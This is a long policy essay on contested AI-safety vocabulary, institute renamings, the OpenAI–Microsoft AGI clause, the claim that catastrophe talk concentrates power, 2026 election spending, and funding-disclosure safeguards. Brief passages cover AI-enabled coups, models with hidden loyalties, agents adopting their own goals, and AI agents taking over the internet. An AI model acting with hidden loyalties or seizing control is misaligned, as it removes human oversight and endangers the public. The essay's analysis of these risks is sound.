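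For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Bálint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as wrongly labelled images that confuse a classifier, and few dealt with extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh fear that defining safety narrowly around extinction drives away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public, and turns people who doubt the extinction risk against safety measures in general.

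Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review shows that a lot of published work fits a broad definition, but its method made this result likely. They searched for papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", so ordinary research on robustness counted as safety research. They also left out online forums and most unreviewed papers, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funds AI safety, paid for part of the study, which counts against the idea that donors support only the narrow definition.

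### Why governments renamed their institutes

The British institute has had four names. It began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, then became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November. In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle presented the change as part of a plan for economic growth but said the institute's work would stay the same.

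In June 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would still examine risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but would also serve as industry's main contact in government and oppose foreign rules it considered burdensome. Vice President JD Vance had already told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

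The International Network of AI Safety Institutes then also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). In the network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the members write that they have "re-focused" on the science of evaluation, to build trust and support confident adoption of AI. They don't explain why this required dropping the word "safety". A likely reason is that the American government no longer wanted it, and every member could accept "measurement". The Canadian and Singaporean institutes still have "Safety" in their names.

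Outsiders can learn more from the institutes' new priorities than from their new names. The UK institute still supports alignment research through the Alignment Project, even with "Security" in its name. But someone with evidence that a benefits system wrongly accuses disabled people of fraud now has weaker grounds for asking either institute to look into it than the original American mandate would have given them.

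Albergotti was partly right to warn about partisan arguments, since both governments distanced themselves from work on bias or speech. But a narrower definition might not have preserved the American name, because Vance objected to the emphasis on safety itself. Companies may have welcomed the changes, but ministers' stated reasons came from their own politics.

### A definition of general intelligence worth billions

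Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. For OpenAI and Microsoft, the term also had a financial meaning. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces that meaning through the companies' announcements.

| Date | Test for AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Outperforming humans "at most economically valuable work" | OpenAI's mission |
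| 2019 | None announced | Microsoft could sell some of OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technology |
| 2023 | Reportedly, the ability to earn early investors their maximum profit, about $100 billion | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel of experts verifies it | Microsoft's exclusive rights |
| April 2026 | None mentioned | Payments and licence now have fixed end dates |

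These tests can give different answers about the same system. Suppose an AI system does office work as well as the average skilled adult but can't repair a pipe or lift a patient. It might meet Google DeepMind's definition of "competent AGI", which Jha and colleagues quote, because that covers only non-physical tasks. It would fail the test in OpenAI's charter if office work made up only 40 per cent of the economy's valuable work. Under the reported 2023 test, its abilities would count only if they could produce enough profit. A system that cured a disease could fail that test if it had to give the cure away, even if a less capable system that sold advertising passed.

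The contract also gave OpenAI an incentive to declare AGI early, which could free it from some of its obligations, while Microsoft would gain from a late declaration. The panel that OpenAI announced in October 2025 was a reasonable response because it stopped OpenAI from deciding alone whether it had reached AGI. In February 2026, both companies said the contract's definition of AGI had not changed.

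Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft abandoned the arrangement. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would share revenue with Microsoft until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and The Verge both infer that the AGI clause no longer applies. The payments no longer depend on whether a machine has general intelligence, so the companies don't need to agree on that.

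### "Frontier AI" as a legal category

"Frontier" can refer to how advanced a model is or to how dangerous it is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses the word for models with "cutting-edge capabilities". *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by academics, think-tank researchers and employees of AI companies, defines frontier models as highly capable models that might threaten public safety. Four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum the month the paper came out. The British taskforce adopted the word soon afterwards, in place of "foundation model", a term Stanford researchers introduced in 2021.

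California's law sets its thresholds in computing operations (10²⁶) and annual revenue because legislators need something they can measure. A company can estimate both figures before it releases a model, and the thresholds exempt nearly all universities and small firms.

One objection to a fixed threshold is that it goes out of date. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and better methods cut the computing power needed for the same performance by two-thirds each year. Two years later, another company could match that model with about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. California's law would not treat the second model as a frontier model, but the EU, whose threshold is 10²⁵, would presume that it posed a systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must therefore review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature.

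Another objection is that the largest models are not always the most dangerous. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made this argument in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which also had a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. He warned that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed the current law, which has the same threshold but lighter duties. Neither the bill nor the law covers a small model that rejects qualified job applicants, so the state needs other laws to deal with it.

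Gina Helfrich of the University of Edinburgh wants people to stop using the word "frontier" for AI, partly because it recalls colonial settlers' claims to other people's land. She objects to the metaphor, so a better threshold for which models count as "frontier" would not address her concern. But the threshold matters more than the name to the people whom a law regulates or protects.

### How far companies control these words

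AI companies did not invent most of this vocabulary. Jha and colleagues trace the phrase "AI alignment" to researchers around 2016 who worried about a takeover by advanced AI. Company researchers later gave it a more commercial meaning. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers wrote that models that produced untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text were "not aligned with their users". Many of the critics are academics, but Gabriel was working at DeepMind when he raised the question of who has the right to choose an AI system's values.

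Governments can change the terms, and sometimes the priorities, within months. The British and American AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from their names while Anthropic and OpenAI were still using the word to describe their own work. Companies have the most control over definitions in documents they write themselves, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and misalignment reporting rules.

The Conversation's *What is AI alignment?* argues that public debate and democratic institutions should settle which risks and values count, and that collecting feedback is not enough. OpenAI lets members of the public comment on its Model Spec and has changed many passages as a result, but its own staff approve the final text. For example, a patient could ask OpenAI to protect patients' right to hear about appeals, and OpenAI could refuse.

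## The argument that AI risk narratives concentrate power

A company that warns its product might end the world is also telling people that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Partly for this reason, many critics think talk of AI catastrophe helps the companies that build AI. These critics come from both the left and the right, and they make at least three separate arguments.

### Three arguments from left and right

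The public, politicians and charities have limited attention and money. The distraction argument holds that talk of a future catastrophe uses up some of both, so people whom AI harms today get less help and companies face fewer questions about products already on sale. Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argued this in March 2023 in reply to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna developed the idea in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, which treats prophecies of doom and sales talk as two forms of the same hype. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, has also called such prophecies a distraction.

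The entry-barrier argument is more popular on the right. It holds that frightened legislators pass strict rules, which cost a startup about as much as they cost a large company, and the startup gives up. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the heads of AI companies the bootleggers in the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", because they would profit from rules that sincere campaigners wanted. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Andreessen and Sacks have both invested in startups, so they have a financial interest in lighter rules.

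According to the control argument, fear of AI serves to justify leaving it to a few companies or governments, because letting everyone have something that could kill millions seems reckless. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compares OpenAI to a colonial empire and argues that its mission of protecting humanity helped it justify amassing money, talent and data. Gebru and Émile Torres trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to a group of ideologies shared by those who fear it and those who long for it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that companies use the promise of general intelligence and the race with China to win public support and avoid regulation.

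Whittaker also doubts that stories are the main source of the companies' power. In a 2021 essay, she argued that modern AI depends on data and computing power that a few companies own, and compared their hold over research to that of the American military during the Cold War. Birhane and colleagues quote her remark that these companies "make the water in which AI research swims". If she is right, persuading people to talk about something other than extinction would do little to weaken the companies' dominance of the field.

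### Whether one fear displaces another

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, published three survey experiments in 2025 that tested the distraction argument with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

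*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this counts against the idea that individuals get distracted, but doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The same review cites an opposing argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can hide documented harms. Although people can worry about two problems at once, a Senate committee has limited time for hearings.

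Such a committee might spend ten days a year on AI, all of them on present harms such as biased hiring software. After a public alarm about extinction, it spends eight days on that risk. Present harms then get two days if the committee still has only ten for AI, but twelve if the alarm persuades it to spend twenty. Because the share of time spent on present harms falls in both cases, a test of the distraction argument has to count the days, budgets and enforcement cases devoted to them before and after an alarm.

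The evidence on institutions is mixed. Silva found very few papers at the main AI conferences on the risks most closely linked to catastrophe, so work on those risks has hardly displaced other research there. In 2025, however, the British institute dropped bias from its remit and kept biological weapons. That change is broadly consistent with the distraction argument, but ministers had other political reasons for it.

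Some philosophers reject the choice between worrying about AI's present harms and worrying about future catastrophes. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) is partly a reply to an editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI already poses risks today. It argues that people can care about both. An unlikely danger can deserve attention if it is large enough, and a smaller, more certain danger is not evidence against it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adds that today's harms may make later disasters more likely. For example, a country that can't agree on basic facts because of automated propaganda may respond badly to a pandemic.

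These are good reasons to study both risks, and some measures address both. A law that makes companies report serious failures would help someone investigating a biased benefits system as well as someone worried about rogue agents. But a foundation with one grant left must still choose between the two risks, and it can't do so just by knowing that they are connected.

### When a safety rule keeps competitors out

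The entry-barrier argument depends on costs that are no lower for small companies. If a law requires $5 million of testing a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while a startup with $10 million has to spend half. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes the economist George Stigler, who wrote that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. The paper warns that lawmakers in a hurry to protect the public from a new technology may expose the public to the less obvious danger of regulation that serves the industry.

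Lawmakers can avoid much of the problem by exempting small companies. The stricter duties in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, begin at $500 million in annual revenue, where a $5 million cost would be 1 per cent of revenue. A startup below that threshold would not have to pay it, so Anthropic's support for SB 53 is poor evidence that large AI companies back regulation to hold startups back. A threshold still gives a company just below it a reason to stay small or to sell itself to a larger one.

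Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy". That complaint is partly about the number of laws, and it has some force, since a startup with customers in all fifty states may have to pay for someone to read fifty laws, even if each one is mild. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei rejected the charge, and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

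A rule can also favour large companies without mentioning size. A developer that lets the public download its model can't obey an order to withdraw it, because copies are already on other people's computers, while a company that runs its model only on its own servers can switch it off in minutes. Such an order would therefore hurt open-weight developers, whose cheap models take customers away from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. But it is also a real safety problem that these models can't be recalled. A company could ask for such a rule to hurt competitors, to improve safety, or both, and nobody can tell which from the rule's wording.

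### Keeping a dangerous technology in few hands

The control argument disputes the claim that limiting powerful AI to fewer companies makes the public safer. If each company with a very powerful model independently has a 1 per cent chance of accidentally causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18 per cent with 20 companies and 1 per cent with only one. But if a single company, or the government that controls it, also has a 20 per cent chance of using its monopoly to seize power, the total risk is about 21 per cent, and the public is no safer. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and people who fear accidents most will tend to accept a monopoly that people who fear tyranny would reject.

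Critics are responding to a premise that others have held, that some technologies are too dangerous to share. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that if a future discovery made mass destruction easy, preventing that destruction might require extensive surveillance and a much stronger form of global government. His argument is conditional on such a discovery, and he also discusses the danger of tyranny, but a government that already wanted these powers could use the argument to justify them.

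Safety researchers have since written some of the most detailed warnings about concentrated power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people could use AI to take over a state. A general planning a coup today needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. He would no longer need it if AI systems that obeyed him could do their work. The three researchers want companies and governments to check models for hidden loyalties and to prevent any one person from controlling the most capable systems. So it is wrong to say that people who worry about catastrophe ignore power, though they don't all give it the same weight.

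OpenAI's history shows how a fear of concentrated power can produce more of it. Emails disclosed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company show its founders discussing the risk of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. They set up OpenAI as a nonprofit rival to DeepMind to prevent this, and the nonprofit now controls a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### What people say when they oppose rules

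If companies gained power mostly by spreading fear, journalists who cover AI regulation should often find them doing so. The study of capture in 100 news articles by Birhane and colleagues is a rough check on this. The researchers also recorded the arguments people used to justify capture, which appeared in 49 of the articles, and sorted them into 11 types.

The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15 and appeals to competitiveness in 12. Appeals to the national interest were also among the top four, and seven articles complained about inconsistent rules. None of the 11 types of argument was a warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. Appeals to the national interest came closest because they often involved a fear of falling behind other countries, but people used that fear to argue for fewer rules.

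This result fits poorly with the claim that companies win mainly by frightening people, but doesn't refute it. The coders recorded an argument only where it served to justify capture. Their list of mechanisms includes playing down risks and hyping what the technology can do, but not exaggerating risks. They could therefore have missed a company that used fear to obtain a rule it wanted.

The sample also has serious limits. Researchers drew 25 of the articles from a collection they had shared in a private forum, which they chose because it concerned regulation and capture. The other 75 came from Reuters and covered periods around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The two sources gave very different results. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the forum articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles, and officials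 moving between government and industry appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent respectively.

The latest articles date from March 2025, so the study doesn't cover the autumn of 2026, when the heads of the leading companies publicly called for a slowdown. Counting articles is also a poor way to measure influence, since one private meeting may matter more than twenty speeches. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge possible bias in their sampling and in Reuters' reporting, and suggest comparing news agencies from different countries.

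### What companies say and what they pay for

A company that wanted strict rules to keep competitors out would lobby for them in private as well as in public. OpenAI has often opposed such rules instead. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models, but a month later TIME reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied EU officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk under the AI Act. In 2025 Altman told senators that a requirement for government approval before a release would be "disastrous". OpenAI may still benefit from its warnings in other ways, such as by gaining a reputation for honesty.

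Leading the Future, the largest campaign fund in AI politics, also opposes strict rules. It is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. It announced about $125 million in donations and pledges. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. The network wants one federal law to override the states' laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) adds that the network aims to punish legislators who push for state rules. Brockman gave the money personally, so it does not prove what OpenAI wants, but he helps run a company that says its technology could be catastrophic.

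Anthropic took the other side in February 2026, giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This matches Anthropic's public statements better than the Brockmans' donation matches OpenAI's. But Anthropic also drafted a federal bill, which leaked that autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. In overriding state law, the draft partly resembled what Leading the Future wanted, although it would have replaced the state safety duties with federal ones.

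AI companies pay for opposing campaigns, so the industry doesn't have a single strategy. A critic could answer that Anthropic and OpenAI are each backing the rules that suit them best. That may be true, but it wouldn't mean that fear of catastrophe benefits all AI companies.

### The elections of November 2026

Gage counted $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs on the 2026 elections. Groups that favoured light regulation spent $27.9 million, less than a quarter of what Leading the Future had announced. Groups that favoured safety rules, or opposed the industry on populist grounds, spent $44.4 million. Anthropic's gift could account for at most 45 per cent of that, and probably less, because Public First Action can also spend money in other ways. Still, some of the pro-regulation money came from a company that the rules would cover.

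The most expensive fight was a Democratic congressional primary in New York. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI safety bill, lost it to Micah Lasher in June. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing The Intercept's analysis of federal records, reports that the two main networks spent $21.3 million to support or oppose him, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He may be right, but his loss may also discourage legislators elsewhere from writing similar bills.

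Most Republicans whom the AI super PACs supported in the general election lost, as did the super PACs' biggest single bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, which is not neutral because it spent money to bring about these results, called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Democrats won control of Congress that night, and Republicans with other backers lost too.

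By late October, only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to closely contested general-election races, where money might have mattered most. Leading the Future still had $34 million in the bank. It had also routed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules. The results therefore can't show how spending all that money on close races would have affected them.

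Voters in the 2026 midterms were angry about AI, but not mainly because of extinction risk. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasises opposition to data centres. According to Gage, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry, and 56 per cent of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. If warnings of catastrophe had distracted the public from everything else, voters would probably have paid less attention to local data centres.

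### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, while it was fighting Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the youth-led group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy had brought one to his home, and that OpenAI had asked for his private messages about SB 53, which Encode was supporting at the time. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog, The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for a list of the journalists, officials and former employees the group had talked to about the company.

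Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, replied that the company wanted to find out whether Musk was secretly funding its critics, and that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case. A company in a lawsuit can reasonably ask who is paying for the other side, but it is harder to see why OpenAI needed a lawyer's messages about a state bill. A large company can also afford such a dispute much more easily than a nonprofit with a few employees, even if a judge later narrows the request.

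Several of the nonprofits warn about catastrophic risk. OpenAI's treatment of them would be odd if such warnings mainly helped its business.

### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

Many people who warn of catastrophe have no stake in an AI company, and some have given one up. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, and Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth. Campaigners such as PauseAI want the companies to stop, which the companies would be unlikely to ask for in their own marketing. These examples refute the claim that the fear is just advertising. The entry-barrier argument could still be right, because sincere warnings can also lead to rules that protect established companies from new competitors.

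Sacks has sometimes claimed more than that argument requires. According to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), he suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was "orchestrated". Coxon had publicly accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly just as it was preparing to sell shares, so orchestrating his resignation would have been a considerable risk for the company.

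Optimism about AI can concentrate power too. Someone who believes that AI will bring abundance, and that China will win if America hesitates, can ask for public money, exemptions from planning rules and a ban on state regulation. In *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that developers should take responsibility for safety. Giving developers that responsibility would leave the most important decisions with the few companies he accuses of wanting too much power.

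The same person may also tell both stories. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, once advised people to ignore Musk's fears about AI but by 2023 was calling it an existential risk, according to headlines cited in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts the hopeful part more than he argues for it. Looking at what an author asks a government to do helps in judging who benefits from either story.

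### Whether a slower pace would favour the leaders

In that essay, from September 2026, Amodei asked the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Under his three-step plan, companies would accept embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Altman and Musk quickly agreed. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sarah Heck, Anthropic's policy chief, also called for a national law under which the government could block unsafe models. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya replied that Amodei wanted to "stop open source and concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic".

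The effect of a speed limit on AI development depends on who has to obey it. Suppose the leading developer scores 120 on a measure of ability and a rival scores 114, with both gaining 12 points a year. The rival is six months behind. If a law halves everyone's speed, the rival will need a full year to reach 120, and the leader can charge extra for its better model for twice as long. If the law slows only models above 120, the rival will still get there in six months. By then the leader will have reached 123, and at the slower speed a three-point lead is again six months.

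A slowdown could also benefit all the leading companies. If each spends $5 billion on a new model every six months, and they agree to do so only once a year, each saves $5 billion a year while customers wait longer for improvements. In most industries, competition authorities would treat such an agreement as a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also writes that companies could gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That would make agreement easier, but a critic would expect a cartel to want the same thing. Altman's and Musk's support is consistent with either concern for safety or commercial self-interest. Musk also had a business reason to be friendly to Anthropic, which is a major customer of his data centres.

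The political scientist Dave Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He also expects the evaluators either to hope for jobs at Anthropic or to lack the skills to challenge it, because it pays so much more than they earn. Karpf would rather have the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law against AI companies more aggressively. Anthropic's decision seven months earlier to drop its promise to pause training gives some support to his prediction about revisions.

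Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, and to ask for nothing in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted product liability (lawsuits by people a product has harmed), rather than a system of approvals, to discipline the industry. Europe's stricter liability rules take effect on 9 December. One advantage of liability is that no company can use it to keep a competitor from launching a product. But it works badly for the largest disasters, because a startup worth $10 million can't pay for $1 billion of damage and so has less reason to prevent it. A company that slows down alone may also lose its customers to a less careful one, which is Anthropic's main reason for wanting everyone to slow down together.

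In November Amodei proposed five principles for a law, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he admits to "a real tension" in Anthropic's strategy. The company hopes others will copy its safety practices, which works better if it leads the industry, but leading also speeds everyone up. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders face a difficulty because this theory counts Anthropic's commercial success as good for safety, so almost anything that helps the company can seem to help the public too.

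A slowdown would probably favour today's leading companies over newcomers, especially if those companies negotiated the limits themselves. It is less clear that it would favour Anthropic over OpenAI or Google. If Heck's proposal became law and Anthropic stayed ahead, it would be the first to submit each new level of model for approval and the first to risk a refusal. Its competitors could learn from the decision before they applied.

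## Safeguards against funder and company influence

Medicine, air pollution research and accounting have found ways to limit the influence of whoever pays for the evidence. People who work on AI are now copying these methods. They can require researchers to disclose their funding, put a committee between the funder and the researcher, send auditors into companies, or give outsiders legal protection and their own computers.

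### Declaring the money

Medical journals have the best-known disclosure rules. Many use a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, on which authors list all support for the work itself, with no time limit, and any related grants, fees, shares, patents or board seats from the previous 36 months. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, introduced a similar rule in 2020. Authors add the disclosure only to the final version of a paper, because reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote it. Other leading AI conferences ask about conflicts mainly to stop people from reviewing their colleagues' work. Much AI safety research appears only on websites, where no editor asks about financial interests.

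Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the norms for disclosing industry funding in technology research "lenient". Strict rules also fail if nobody checks the disclosures. In the study of 295 social media papers described earlier, the papers left out most of the ties to industry, although the journals had disclosure rules. American medicine partly addresses this problem with a public database in which drug and device makers must report what they pay doctors, so anyone can compare those reports with what a doctor declares. AI companies have no similar duty to list the academics they pay.

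Disclosure may not make anyone less biased. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins with the help of an adviser who had seen it up close. Advisers paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested about $20 if their incentive was secret, and about $24 if it was disclosed. Guessers who knew about the incentive allowed for it, but not enough, and earned less than those who weren't told. Some advisers may have felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate. Scientists with reputations to protect may behave better than the advisers in this experiment, and Sunita Sah and Loewenstein later found that advisers who had to disclose conflicts of interest often avoided them when they had the choice.

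Experts also struggle to use conflict-of-interest disclosures. In a 2019 randomised trial at a medical journal, covering nearly 1,500 manuscripts, some reviewers saw the authors' disclosures and others did not. The disclosures made no difference to their ratings. In a 2012 American experiment, doctors did react to industry funding, but they marked down rigorous trials as well as poor ones. Readers of AI safety research could likewise overlook a conflict of interest or discount sound work because of who funded it.

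Registering a study's plan in advance may be a stronger safeguard than disclosing its funding. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that weren't registered before they began. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart trials funded by the US government. They found that 17 of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became compulsory, showed a benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Other things also changed in those years, but researchers certainly had less freedom to pick a flattering outcome afterwards. An AI company could register a safety test in the same way, and readers would then notice if it never published the score.

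### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to summarise research for governments. It has 40 members and is co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In June, the UN (2025) circulated a draft of the founding resolution that only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires disclosure both at nomination and afterwards. It also requires the UN to publish voluntary donations, but doesn't require it to publish members' disclosures.

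Four members of the UN's AI panel work mainly for large American technology companies, according to *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* by Oweke, who previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries. Oweke adds that the resolution left the panel to devise its own procedures, whereas member states set the conflict-of-interest rules for the UN's climate panel. Conflicts can also come from governments. Ukraine objected that Russia's nominee helped to manage a state-owned bank, according to the UN record of the vote on the members.

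In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) named its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy built on technology wealth. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the panel gave no amounts or conditions for the donations and no declarations of interests by individual members, though they said this was not evidence of capture. By comparison, they wrote, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps them confidential but has a standing committee to review them. The article discloses that Dignum had sat on the UN body that recommended creating the AI panel, and that the website that published the article has taken money from the Omidyar Network.

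On 21 September the UN's AI panel published its first brief, on the Hugging Face break-in. Four days later, *UN Acknowledges ‘Conflicts’ of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. These ties are a reason to check the panel's work, but they don't show that its findings were wrong.

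The panel has a reasonable defence. The UN's *FAQ* explains that members must disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity, and that the UN does not review or approve their findings. Members also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, presents the panel as a good example because the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. The UN may have handled every conflict properly, but outsiders can't confirm this because they can't see what members declared or who stepped aside from which discussion.

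Full publication would leave a harder dispute unresolved. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), treated a company's carelessness as a technical mystery about its model and gave too little weight to legal liability. This is partly unfair, because the brief calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson, although it considers agents that adopt their own goals a graver concern. That emphasis fits the work of Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, but he was warning about such agents before he founded it. Although the UN's *Panel Members* page lists his role there, readers can't learn from a declaration of interests what a different panel would have written. As with the cardiologists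 whom the drug companies funded, the important decision may have been whom to appoint.

One alternative is to exclude people with certain ties. The European Union (2025) wants experts on the AI Act's scientific panel to be independent of any company that provides AI. The same rule would exclude the UN panel's four industry employees. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. Neither rule covers ties to philanthropists.

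Exclusion can also deprive a body of experts. From 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* barred people with a financial interest in a relevant company from writing its reviews and editorials. In 2002 the editors relaxed the rule to allow small sums, because in two years they had published only one review of a new kind of drug treatment. The pool of people who understand frontier models is probably even smaller.

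### The Health Effects Institute

Another approach is to take the industry's money but keep the industry away from the research. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has done this since 1980. American carmakers needed evidence about the health effects of exhaust fumes, but few people would have trusted studies that the carmakers ran themselves, and the carmakers didn't trust the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They agreed to split the cost of an institute that neither would control. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor. The EPA and the vehicle industry each still provide about half of its core budget, and the manufacturers divide their half according to sales. A study passes through these steps:

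1. The EPA, the companies and others suggest subjects.
2. A research committee of outside scientists holds an open competition, chooses the winners and supervises their work.
3. A separate review committee, which had no part in choosing or supervising the study, examines the final report and writes a commentary on it.
4. The institute publishes the report and the commentary together, whatever the result, and takes no position on what the government should do.

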